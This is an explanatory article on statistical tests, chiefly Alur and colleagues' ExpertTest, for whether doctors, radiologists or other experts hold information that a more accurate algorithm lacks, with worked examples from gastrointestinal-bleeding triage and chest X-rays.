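# When an Expert's Private Information Justifies Human Review of a More Accurate AI

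## What an expert can know that an algorithm does not

In human review, a person must approve, correct or reject what an algorithm proposes before it takes effect. Doctors review risk scores this way, judges review predictions of reoffending, and a growing number of people review text and code written by AI models. Algorithms often make fewer mistakes than their reviewers, which weakens the usual reason for review, that people catch the machine's mistakes. But a less accurate person may still have information about a case that the algorithm lacks, and some researchers take this as a reason to keep the person involved.

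Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut, and the doctor must decide whether to admit the patient or send them home. The doctor has the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that turns nine patient characteristics, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home, and this patient scores 1. Then the doctor asks about medication, and the patient mentions a blood thinner. Blood thinners raise the risk of severe bleeding, but the score leaves them out, and the patient's electronic record may leave them out too. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describe this gap in the score, and their notation fits the case:

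- Y, the outcome, is what the decision turns on. Here it is whether the patient needs hospital care. Alur and colleagues count patients who needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, who died within 30 days, or who went home and returned for admission within 30 days.
- X, the features, is the recorded information that the algorithm can use: the nine characteristics.
- U, the private information, is what the expert has and the algorithm lacks: the blood thinner.
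- Ŷ, the expert judgement, is the doctor's own verdict. A decision to admit counts as a prediction that the patient needs hospital care.

Both Y and Ŷ may depend on X and U, each with some random noise. The doctor can add information only if U affects both Y and Ŷ. The blood thinner must change the patient's risk, and the doctor must respond to the drug. If either link fails, Ŷ adds no information about Y once we know X, which statisticians call conditional independence.

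### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1954 book that shaped this debate, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a statistical rule predicts better when both have the same data and only a few outcomes are possible. He concluded that the rule does at least as well. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence back to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in the 1920s scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, each worth 0 or 1, and added up the points. When this method predicted that a man was unlikely to violate parole, it was correct 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. When it predicted a likely violation, it was correct 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the method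 gave a prediction for every man.

Later reviews reached the same conclusion. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in *Science* in 1989 that simple formulas usually beat experts. Recht also cites Grove and colleagues' 2000 meta-analysis of 136 predictions. Mechanical methods were more accurate than clinicians by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of them, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in less than 6%.

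Meehl also gave the best-known example in favor of human judgment. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table still gives a 90% chance that he will go, while anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero.

The example is consistent with the reviews, as a made-up count shows. Suppose Glotz goes to the movies on 900 of 1,000 Fridays. The table always predicts that he will go, so it is right 900 times. On 10 of the other Fridays, a broken leg keeps him at home. A friend who overrules the table only on those 10 is right 910 times. But suppose the friend also overrules it on 30 ordinary Fridays, because it is raining or Glotz looks tired, and Glotz goes anyway on 27 of them. The friend has then gained 13 correct predictions and lost 27, and is right 886 times, which is worse than the table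 despite knowing about every broken leg.

Experts can also be less accurate than an algorithm because they use the recorded information badly. Alur and colleagues give a stylised case in which, leaving out the noise, Y = X + U. The algorithm is given only X, so it predicts X. The expert sees both X and U but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and predicts sign(X) + sign(U), where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If X is 3 or −3 and U is 1 or −1, the algorithm always misses by 1 and the expert always misses by 2. But anyone who has both X and the expert's prediction can subtract sign(X) from that prediction to get U, then add X to predict Y exactly.

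Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, treat the two findings as separate conditions. Their "Meehl's Postulate" holds when the algorithm beats the human both at detecting a disease and at ruling it out. Their "Broken Leg" condition holds when the human is right and the algorithm is wrong in at least some cases among the sick and some among the healthy. Both conditions can hold at once. In one data set they analyse, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time and the radiologists alone 76%. The radiologists stood by a correct answer against wrong advice 202 times, but they also stood by a wrong answer against correct advice 238 times. With the advice, they were right only 77% of the time. Some of the 202 may have been luck, since a human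 will sometimes be right by chance when an imperfect AI is wrong.

Meehl himself proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they say a patient is a broken-leg case, and ignoring such claims if the table does better: "always the actuary will have the final word." Recht replies that this test favors the table by design. Once we judge predictions by their average score and require the same prediction for everyone with the same X, the best prediction for each group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. A rule built from past frequencies is then very hard to beat, as long as the future resembles the past. This explains why formulas keep outperforming experts, but it does not justify the overrides of an expert who sees too many exceptions. It also shows where U would help, since a doctor who knows about the blood thinner can tell apart two patients to whom the score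 must give the same number.

### Facts, skills and goals

People often use "private information" to mean one of three things an expert may have: a fact that nobody recorded, a skill that nobody modelled, or a goal that the algorithm does not optimize for. Only the facts and skills are information about the outcome Y.

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which people had information that an AI model lacked. The model estimated house prices from a table of data, and participants saw its estimate together with a photograph of the house. A house's appearance affects its price, and the participants' final estimates were better than those of either the model or people working alone. But such information stays private only until someone records it. A hospital, for example, could add a box for blood thinners to the form. Recht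 points out that language models can now process detailed electronic health records, so more of what a clinician notices can become part of X.

In a further experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people and an AI classified the same images but differed in their ability to interpret them. Again, the combination did better than either alone. Such a skill counts as information only relative to a particular algorithm, because a better model could in principle learn to see whatever the person sees in the same pixels. In contrast, no model can use a photograph it was not given. The framework of Alur and colleagues reflects this difference by letting X stand for either the raw inputs or one algorithm's prediction. An expert whose only advantage is a better reading of those inputs adds information only when X is the prediction.

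Experts may also depart from an algorithm's recommendations because they have different goals, which are not private information about the outcome. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied courts that gave judges a risk score to use in sentencing. The judges departed systematically from the associated recommendations, which suggested that they had other objectives. The working-paper version reports that they were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. A judge who does this may fully agree with the score about the risk and still think that a young person deserves a second chance. Age is already on file, so leniency based on age adds no information about Y beyond what is in X. Emergency doctors who admit most bleeding patients for fear of missing a dangerous case are likewise acting on a view about which error is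 worse. The judges and the doctors may well be right, but the case for letting them act this way has to rest on the merits of their goals.

Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, also treat objectives, inputs and internal processing as separate ways in which human and machine decisions differ. Their example of a different objective is a banker who cares about the relationship with a client as well as the risk of default. They also discuss a case that is harder to classify, in which a tool used in hospitals predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their need for care. This contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white patients. A doctor who overruled the tool could have seemed to have a different goal, when in fact the tool was predicting the wrong Y. We have to settle what Y is before we can say whether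 an expert's disagreement carries information about it.

### Complementarity as a measure

Researchers use the word complementarity for the result that everyone hopes for, in which a human and an AI together do better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the standard definition in terms of loss, a number that measures how far predictions fall from the truth. On a given set of cases, the team achieves complementarity if

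L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }.

Human-AI complementarity means that one human and one AI perform better together than either does alone. A doctor who improves with the help of an algorithm's score, but still does worse than the score alone, does not meet this definition. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the idea to larger groups, where the result also depends on who takes part and in what order.

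An expert can have private information without creating complementarity. Glotz's friend is an example, and the same thing may happen in clinics. Campagner and colleagues found that the team beat both of its members in only three of their seven clinical data sets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. This shows that they judged poorly when to overrule the AI, but they may still have had information it lacked.

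Ferrario and colleagues have broader doubts about complementarity as a gold standard. It lacks a clear theory of how the two sets of inputs produce a better joint decision. Measuring it requires the true outcomes, so it is useful for evaluating last year's admissions but not for deciding tonight whether to follow the score. It is also purely relative, so a bad doctor and a bad algorithm can achieve it if they perform slightly better together than either does alone. An average gain can hide a loss for some group of patients. Complementarity also ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort people spent to get it.

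They respond by keeping the measure but giving it a smaller role. They draw on computational reliabilism, the philosophical theory that we are justified in accepting a computational process's output if the process is reliable for the task. A track record of complementarity then counts as one piece of evidence that a human and an AI, working together under a fixed procedure, form a reliable process. Other evidence concerns whether the procedure meets the scientific standards of its field, and whether the institution trains users, monitors errors and manages updates. This view does not require complementarity, because a person who simply deferred to an AI that made no errors would still be part of a reliable process, even though no team could outperform that AI.

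To account for size and cost, they define the gain as Δ = min{ L(human), L(AI) } − L(team), and the net gain as Δ − λc. Here c is the cost of the interaction, for example in staff hours, and λ is the minimum improvement per unit of cost that the institution demands. They also propose a reporting checklist that covers the three losses, the cost, the value of λ, and how the institution chose it. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a compliance target.

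This is a sensible repair, but much of the disagreement then becomes disagreement about the value of λ. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that institutions set λ by internal policy, by analogy with thresholds from fields such as health economics, or by consulting experts and the people affected, and they accept that institutions may choose different values. Two hospitals with identical data could therefore disagree about whether the same reviewer is worth the cost, though each would at least have to explain its decision.

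### Three roles for a person

Even when human review brings a net gain, a hospital still has to decide what the person should do. The emergency doctor finds out about the blood thinner, decides whether to admit the patient, and answers for the decision if it turns out badly. A hospital could divide these jobs. A nurse could ask about medication and enter the reply into an improved score, the score could determine who is admitted, and a senior physician could answer for the results. Meehl's scheme already allowed for such a division. In Recht's account of it, a clinician may be indispensable for observing and recording a patient's behaviour or facial expressions, even where a formula then makes the prediction.

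When someone has private information about a case, that is a reason to ask them for it, but letting them make the decision needs a further argument. For example, a doctor might be unable to pass the information on in a form the algorithm can use, or the doctor's overrides might have been right more often than wrong. Given the record above, Glotz's friend should report the broken leg and leave the prediction to an updated table. Responsibility for the decision is a separate matter, because institutions and laws may assign it to someone who has no private information about the case.

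## A statistical test for whether the expert adds information

Comparing the accuracy of a hospital's doctors with the score's cannot establish whether the doctors have private information. To see why, suppose that the four combinations of X and U are equally likely in the stylised case from the previous section, where Y = X + U.

| X | U | Outcome Y | Algorithm predicts | Expert predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
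| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| −3 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 |

The mean squared error is 1 for the algorithm and 4 for the expert. Part of this gap comes from scale, since the expert's predictions run from −2 to 2 and the outcomes from −4 to 4. Doubling every prediction is the best linear correction, and it reduces the expert's error to 2, still twice the algorithm's. But combining the expert's prediction with X reduces the error to 0.

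An inattentive expert who ignores U and predicts sign(X) has an error of 5. Multiplying these predictions by 3 makes them identical to the algorithm's and reduces the error to 1. After this correction, the inattentive expert looks better than the attentive one, despite adding no information that the algorithm lacks.

Alur and colleagues simulated a version with continuous values and random noise. The algorithm's error was 1.33 and the expert's was 2.67, or 1.92 after the best linear correction. Because accuracy is such a poor guide, they test for the information directly. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the data may lead us to reject, is

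H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X.

This is the conditional independence described earlier. The condition "given X" matters because Y and the inattentive expert's predictions both follow X, so they rise and fall together across the whole table. When X is 3, however, this expert always predicts 1, whether Y is 4 or 2. In the same cases, the attentive expert predicts 2 when Y is 4 and 0 when Y is 2, which violates H₀.

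### Swapping verdicts between similar cases

Alur and colleagues call their procedure ExpertTest. It needs only past cases with their features, the expert's verdicts and the outcomes.

1. Find the two cases with the most similar features and set them aside as a pair. Repeat with the remaining cases until there are m pairs.
2. Compute the expert's loss on the real data, for example the number of wrong verdicts.
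3. Toss a fair coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two verdicts, leaving the features and outcomes where they are. Compute the loss on this synthetic data set.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are K synthetic data sets, for example 1,000.
5. Let τ be the share of synthetic data sets with a lower loss than the real one, settling ties by coin toss. Reject H₀ if τ is small. The p-value is τ plus 1/(K + 1), which is close to τ itself when K is large.

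For two cases in the example with X = 3, one with U = 1 and the other with U = −1, the attentive expert's squared errors add up to 4 + 4 = 8. If we swap the two predictions, they add up to 16 + 0 = 16. Swapping predictions between two cases with the same U changes nothing. With ten pairs that differ in U, a synthetic data set can match the real loss only if all ten coins come up tails, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The inattentive expert always makes the same prediction for both cases in a pair, so every swap leaves the loss unchanged and τ is near one half.

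Suppose H₀ holds, and a doctor admitted one of two patients with identical features and sent the other home. The opposite decisions were equally likely, whatever happened to the patients afterwards. The real data set is therefore like one more shuffled copy, and its loss is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1, which is why the rank can be used to calculate a p-value. If the real loss is lower than nearly all the others, either the expert was lucky or H₀ is false. The test doesn't require a model of how the expert thinks or another algorithm to compare the expert with.

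In the simulation above, Alur and colleagues drew 1,000 cases in each run and formed 100 pairs. ExpertTest rejected H₀ in 94% of runs at the usual 5% threshold. When they matched the cases on U as well as X, which left the expert with no private information, the test rejected H₀ in 3% of runs.

### What the validity theorem assumes

Exact matches are rare in most data, and poor matches can make an expert look better informed than they are. Suppose a doctor admits patients based only on their pulse, and we pair a patient whose pulse is 80 with one whose pulse is 120. The faster pulse explains both the doctor's decision to admit and the patient's worse outcome. Swapping the two decisions would raise the loss, so we would credit the doctor with private information even though the pulse was in the data.

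The main theorem in the paper limits how often such false alarms occur. It assumes that the cases are independent draws from one population. If H₀ is true, then

P(τ ≤ α) ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^m] + 1/(K + 1).

Here α is the chosen threshold, such as 0.05, and ε measures the worst mismatch. It is the largest gap, across all pairs, between one half and the true probability under H₀ that the two verdicts are arranged one way rather than swapped. When the features in every pair are identical, ε is 0 and the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a small term that shrinks as K grows.

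The guarantee weakens quickly once the matches are imperfect. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.001, the term in square brackets is about 0.10, twice the usual threshold. If ε is 0.01, the term is 0.63 and the bound is useless. This is a worst case, but the problem also appears in simulation. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three continuous features and an expert who had no private information. The false-alarm rate climbed steeply as they used more pairs, and it reached 100% when they paired all 500 cases.

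A further theorem covers inexact matches in large samples. It adds the assumption that the probability of any given expert verdict changes only gradually as the features change. A doctor who follows a guideline with a sharp cutoff would violate this assumption. The theorem makes no such assumption about the outcomes. The false alarm rate then approaches the chosen rate as the number of cases n grows, provided that the number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1/d), where d is the number of features. With nine features and 3,617 patients, n^(1/d) is only about 2.5, so a study of that size has to rely on finding patients who match exactly.

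### The doctors and the bleeding score

The hospital data allow exact matches because the Glasgow-Blatchford score first converts its inputs into a few coarse levels. Alur and colleagues used the records of 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. About 42% had an adverse outcome that counts as needing hospital care, and the doctors admitted 86% of all the patients.

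The study compares the doctors with rules that admit every patient whose score is above some threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing care whom the doctor or rule admits. Specificity is the share of the other patients whom the doctor or rule sends home.

| Who decides | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
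| Admit if score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

They then ran ExpertTest with 1,000 synthetic data sets, pairing patients on the nine inputs to the score. With yes-or-no verdicts and outcomes, a swap can change the loss only if the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed care. The swap adds two mistakes if the doctors admitted the patient who needed care, and removes two if they admitted the other.

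| Pairs | p-value | Swaps that raise the loss | Swaps that lower the loss | Pairs that match exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 5 | 1 | all |
| 250 | 0.003 | 12 | 1 | all |
| 500 | below 0.001 | 21 | 2 | all |
| 1,000 | below 0.001 | 42 | 2 | all |
| 1,808 | below 0.001 | 66 | 4 | all but 265 |

In the run with 1,000 identical pairs, 44 pairs could count as evidence for or against the doctors, and the doctors ordered the two patients correctly in 42 of them. Under H₀, each of these pairs is a fair coin toss. The chance of at least 42 heads in 44 tosses is less than one in ten billion, so luck is not a serious explanation.

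The doctors' caution is not a problem either. A doctor who admits almost everyone gives few pairs different verdicts, but this does not bias those pairs in either direction. Every swap that changes the number of mistakes adds or removes one missed patient and one needless admission together, so the result does not depend on how we weigh the two kinds of mistake. This is useful because a doctor's goals are easy to confuse with a doctor's information, as the previous section explained.

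### Are these doctors less accurate than the score?

The paper presents the study as a case where experts are less accurate than an algorithm but still add information. In a plain-language summary, Alur, the first author, writes that the score can achieve "substantially better accuracy at comparable sensitivity levels." The table supports this only if we count a sensitivity of 97% or 98% as comparable to 99%.

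The patient counts here are rough estimates from the rounded figures. About 1,500 of the patients needed care and about 2,100 did not. Compared with the doctors, admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have avoided about 190 needless admissions and sent home about 15 more patients who needed care. The most accurate rule, which admits patients with scores above 7, would have sent home about 400 patients who needed care, compared with about 15 for the doctors. Emergency departments would not adopt a rule that misses so many of these patients, even though it is 79% accurate.

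At the doctors' sensitivity of 99%, the score does no better than the doctors. Admitting everyone with a score above 0 gives an accuracy of 53%, against 55% for the doctors, a difference within the margin of error. The specificity of this rule is 19%, against 24% for the doctors. This comparison is the relevant one for many hospitals because guidelines expect an algorithmic rule for this decision to reach a sensitivity of at least 99%, as Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) report in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, a follow-up on the same patients.

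The doctors may therefore be better than the score at their assigned job of missing almost nobody, which makes the study a weaker illustration of the paper's central claim than it first appears. The claim does not depend on the study, because the example with X and U proves that a less accurate expert can hold information that the algorithm lacks.

### How much the information is worth

A tiny p-value shows that an effect exists, but the effect can still be small. Of the 1,000 pairs of identical patients, 956 did not affect the test, mostly because the doctors admitted so many patients that both members of a pair usually got the same decision.

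Suppose a coin toss had decided which patient in each of the 1,000 pairs got which of the doctors' two verdicts. On average, this would have added 42 mistakes and removed 2, a net increase of 40 among 2,000 patients. By this rough measure, the doctors' ability to tell identical-looking patients apart added about two percentage points of accuracy, which could still matter a great deal to the patients concerned.

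The follow-up study tried to use the information to predict outcomes. It sorted the patients into seven groups, each containing patients whom a class of simple algorithms could hardly tell apart, and then predicted the outcome in each group with and without the doctor's decision. On 724 held-out patients, the mean squared error was 0.1362 with the doctor's decision and 0.1442 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so the results are compatible with a modest gain or none. The value of the information also depends on which decisions it would change.

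### Private from which algorithm?

Alur and colleagues conclude that no algorithm trained on the nine features can fully capture the information that the doctors use. The paper's more general phrase, "any algorithm trained on the available data," can obscure the restriction to those nine features. The score doesn't include age, for instance. The doctors could pass the test just by noticing that one of two otherwise identical patients was 85 and the other 30, even though hospital computers also have each patient's date of birth.

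The pairing also ignored which of the three hospitals each patient went to. If one hospital treats sicker patients and admits more of them, the swaps would favor the doctors even if no doctor could tell which of two patients in the same emergency room was sicker. Here too, an algorithm could easily have the missing information.

Coarse recording could also explain the result. The score rounds haemoglobin, blood urea nitrogen, blood pressure and pulse into levels, while a doctor can read the exact values. Alur and colleagues checked this by pairing patients on the original measurements. No two patients matched exactly, but most pairs were very close. Among 1,000 pairs, 36 swaps raised the loss and 6 lowered it. So rounding is probably not the explanation, though this version of the test lacks the exact guarantee.

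Newer algorithms use more of the record. *A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* describes a model that predicts death within 30 days from 16 clinical and laboratory variables. It was tested on 7,166 patients from a health system that supplied no training data. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Deaths are only part of the outcome in the triage study, so we cannot infer that this model would account for what the emergency doctors knew. A hospital could check by running ExpertTest again with the 16 variables, or with the new model's prediction, as X.

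### When the decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest treats a doctor's decision as a forecast that doesn't affect the outcome, but admitting a patient is also a treatment. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin to decide which of two identical patients to admit, and both have a bleeding vessel. A specialist finds and closes the admitted patient's vessel, so that patient is recorded as having needed care, while the other patient's bleeding stops by itself at home and is recorded as a case that didn't need care. The pair counts in the doctor's favor even though the doctor chose at random. Enough pairs like this could produce a count as lopsided as 42 to 2.

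Admission can also have the opposite effect, for example when early care prevents a death that would have counted as an adverse outcome. The data alone do not show which effect is larger.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model such effects, but they give reasons to think the problem is milder here than elsewhere. In these hospitals a gastrointestinal specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs an urgent procedure. This removes the worry that emergency doctors order procedures to vindicate their own admissions, but it does not give patients who went home the same chance of a procedure. The researchers could also see when patients who had gone home came back, although they concede in the paper's appendix that a patient who returned to a hospital outside the system would count as never having needed care. In the follow-up they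 add that a doctor's decision does not affect how severe the patient's condition is at that moment. This is true, but the recorded outcome consists of procedures, deaths and readmissions, all of which come later.

*Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (Athey, Nareklishvili and Spiess, 2026) uses the same null hypothesis, that treatment and outcome are independent given the recorded features, to test whether a treatment has any effect. The paper assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how each person would fare with or without it. In the hospital, this would mean that the doctors have no useful private information, so a rejection would be evidence that admission changes outcomes. Alur and colleagues instead assume that admission does not change outcomes, so they read a rejection as evidence of private information.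 If a hospital makes neither assumption, a rejection shows only that at least one of the two explanations is true.

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) prove in *Discretion in the Loop* that records of actions and outcomes cannot always show whether an adviser uses private information to choose a helpful action for the right person. They construct two causal models that produce exactly the same records. The adviser uses private information this way in only one of them, so no statistical test on those records can tell the models apart, however many cases there are.

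They met the problem in practice when they applied a version of ExpertTest to college advising at Georgia State University, where advisers worked alongside an algorithm that flagged students at risk. The cleaned data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings, and advisers had logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave. Five kinds were significantly related to later grades or enrolment among students with similar records. For three of the five, the students who received the help did worse. The help may have been harmful, or the advisers may have spotted students in trouble whom the records did not identify. Students who discussed next term's schedule were more likely to enrol next term, but this may have had little to do with expertise, perhaps because students who plan to return ask about schedules.

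To choose between these explanations, Schechtman and colleagues read the advisers' notes. They found advisers responding to money problems, personal circumstances and other facts missing from the administrative data, which supports the view that private information explains at least some of the help. A hospital could likewise read the notes for the 42 pairs. If the notes on the admitted patients often mentioned a blood thinner or another danger sign that the score leaves out, the case for private information would be much stronger.

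### When the test finds nothing

If a hospital runs ExpertTest and fails to reject H₀, its doctors may still add information. In the study, the p-value with 100 pairs was 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the same doctors passed easily with 250 pairs. Only pairs in which both the verdicts and the outcomes differ count towards the test, and there were just 6 of these among the first 100.

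Simulations by Alur and colleagues suggest how many informative pairs a hospital would need. The outcomes differed in every simulated pair, and the expert matched the two verdicts to the right patients 70% of the time. ExpertTest detected this expertise in about half of the runs with 20 pairs and about 80% of the runs with 40. In the hospital data, 44 of 1,000 pairs were informative. At that rate, a hospital would need about 900 pairs of identical patients to get 40 informative ones. It will need even more data if the expert almost always gives the same verdict or the outcome is rare.

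Alur and colleagues say their results should not be read as recommending automation. A hospital may care about fairness or simplicity as well as accuracy, and there may be moral reasons to prefer a human decision-maker whatever the test finds. They describe private information as necessary for complementarity, which leaves open whether anyone can design a procedure that uses that information well.

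Alur and colleagues also warn that the pairing method works poorly when there are many features. Even with nine coarse inputs, the 2,893 patients in the follow-up's main analysis fell into 669 distinct profiles, most with only a handful of patients. With a full medical record, hardly any two patients would match. Other tests of conditional independence may work better with rich data, but Alur and colleagues cite a proof by the statisticians Shah and Peters that no such test can work in full generality. Every version has to assume something about which patients are similar enough to compare.

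## Cases the algorithm cannot tell apart

ExpertTest needs pairs of cases with matching features, which are hard to find among chest X-rays. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) loosens this requirement by grouping cases that a chosen set of algorithms cannot usefully tell apart, then checking whether an expert can. The method also uses the expert's verdicts to improve the predictions, which raises the question of whether the expert has to make the decision.

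### Indistinguishable subsets

Among patients with a Glasgow-Blatchford score of 3, the score cannot help predict who will need hospital care. These patients would form an indistinguishable subset if the hospital had no other algorithm, but they might not if it also had one that used age, because that algorithm could pick out the older patients.

Formally, let F be the class of algorithms that the hospital could realistically use. Each algorithm f in F turns the features X into a prediction f(X) between 0 and 1. A subset S of cases is α-indistinguishable if, for every f in F,

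|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α.

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Patients in S may differ in many recorded ways, as long as no algorithm in F can make a useful prediction from those differences.

A multicalibrated partition assigns each case to exactly one such subset. A patient's subset may reveal a lot about the patient's risk, but once we know the subset, the algorithms in F provide almost no further information about that risk.

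Alur and colleagues use the partition as follows:

1. Sort past cases into indistinguishable subsets.
2. In each subset, fit a simple rule, such as a straight line, that predicts the outcome Y from the expert's verdict Ŷ alone.
3. For a new case, use X to find its subset, ask the expert for a verdict, and apply that subset's rule.

If the expert's verdicts are unrelated to the outcomes in a subset, the fitted line is flat and the method gives the verdicts no weight there. If the expert is usually wrong in a subset, the line slopes downwards and the method still learns from the verdicts.

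The main theorem guarantees a gain. In each subset k, and for every f in F,

error of the fitted line ≤ error of f − 4 Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α,

where the errors are mean squared errors and Cov_k is the covariance within the subset.

For example, suppose a subset has 100 patients, of whom 50 need care. The best single prediction for all of them is 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. A doctor admits 50 patients, including 40 who need care, and sends home the other 50, including 10 who need it. The fitted line predicts 0.8 for the admitted patients and 0.2 for the others, which lowers the error to 0.16. The covariance between admission and needing care is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, and 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, which equals the reduction in error.

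In the proof, a straight-line fit of Y on the verdict Ŷ removes Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)²/Var(Ŷ) from the variance of Y. Since Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the fit removes at least 4 Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)². An algorithm in F can remove at most 2α, because its covariance with Y is at most α.

The theorem applies to a whole population with a known partition. A hospital has to learn both the partition and the lines from limited data, so the gain may be too small to detect, as it was for the bleeding patients in the previous section.

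### Eight models and three radiologists

Alur and colleagues tested the method on detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. The class F consisted of eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition. The models date from 2021 or earlier, so the result is not a guide to current systems. The researchers compared the models with three radiologists on 500 test images, using the majority vote of five other radiologists as the ground truth. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well.

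On 148 of the images, all eight models predicted disease. The published percentages for this subset imply the following counts.

| Who decides | Diseased patients identified (of 106) | Healthy patients identified (of 42) | Correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

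The radiologists correctly identified some healthy patients whom every model had labelled diseased. Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed all eight models on this subset. Their measure, a rescaled covariance, is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same diagnosis. That makes it a good test of whether a diagnosis carries information, but a poor guide to who should decide. Two of the radiologists were right about one more patient than the models, and the third was right about nine fewer. The radiologists also missed between 7 and 29 diseased patients each, while the models missed none.

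The fitted rule would use these verdicts more cautiously than the radiologists did. About 72% of the patients in the subset had a collapsed lung, compared with 49% of the 35 whom Radiologist 1 called healthy. This verdict is clearly informative, but a hospital worried about missing a collapsed lung would still want to follow up these patients.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage came from how they read the image, not from extra information about the patient. The size of that advantage is uncertain, partly because the truth labels came from other radiologists, who may share their reading habits. The comparison also used the models' yes-or-no answers. Models of this kind usually compute a probability first, and those probabilities might have separated some of the 148 patients.

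### Predicting who escapes

In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and predicted which groups had succeeded. Some participants had no training, while others first saw 4, 8 or 12 labelled examples. The algorithms received 33 features extracted from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages.

Alur and colleagues let F contain every decision tree up to five levels deep. This class is infinite, so they used an existing procedure that improves a predictor step by step until no tree can substantially reduce its error among cases with similar predictions. Cases with similar predictions then form a subset. The resulting predictor was right on 72.2% of new photographs, compared with 67.3% for the best group of participants. But within each of the three subsets that occurred in the test data, every group's predictions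 were still related to the outcome.

Unlike the radiologists, these participants may have had information the algorithm lacked, since a photograph contains much more than its 33 features. Some of their advantage may also reflect a flaw in the partition. The predictor's outputs on the test data were all at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, so if well calibrated, it would have been right at least 90% of the time. It was right only 72.2% of the time, which means it was badly overconfident, and the trees may have been able to extract more from the features. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify that their subsets meet the definition.

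### The expert as a source of data

In this method, the expert supplies a verdict and a fitted rule makes the prediction. A yes-or-no verdict conveys little of what a doctor knows, but Alur and colleagues extend their theorem to richer input, such as free-text notes H. The same guarantee holds when Ŷ is replaced by g(H), a prediction based on the notes, but it is weakened by an allowance for any error in g that a straight-line correction could remove. Once a model can use the notes, a blood thinner mentioned in them moves from U to X.

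This strengthens the earlier point that private information is a reason to ask the expert, but not by itself a reason to let the expert decide. If a rule fitted to past cases combines the doctor's notes or verdict with the rest of the record at least as well as the doctor would, letting the doctor decide would not improve accuracy.

The distinction behind this argument predates the theorem. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, separate the data about a person from the method of combining them, and they count an interviewer's ratings as data. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the related point that the most informative signal combines the expert's private information with the model's prediction. Either the doctor or the model could combine the two.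 The reviews of formulas and experts described earlier favor the model, at least when there are many past cases.

### Models that use experts' notes

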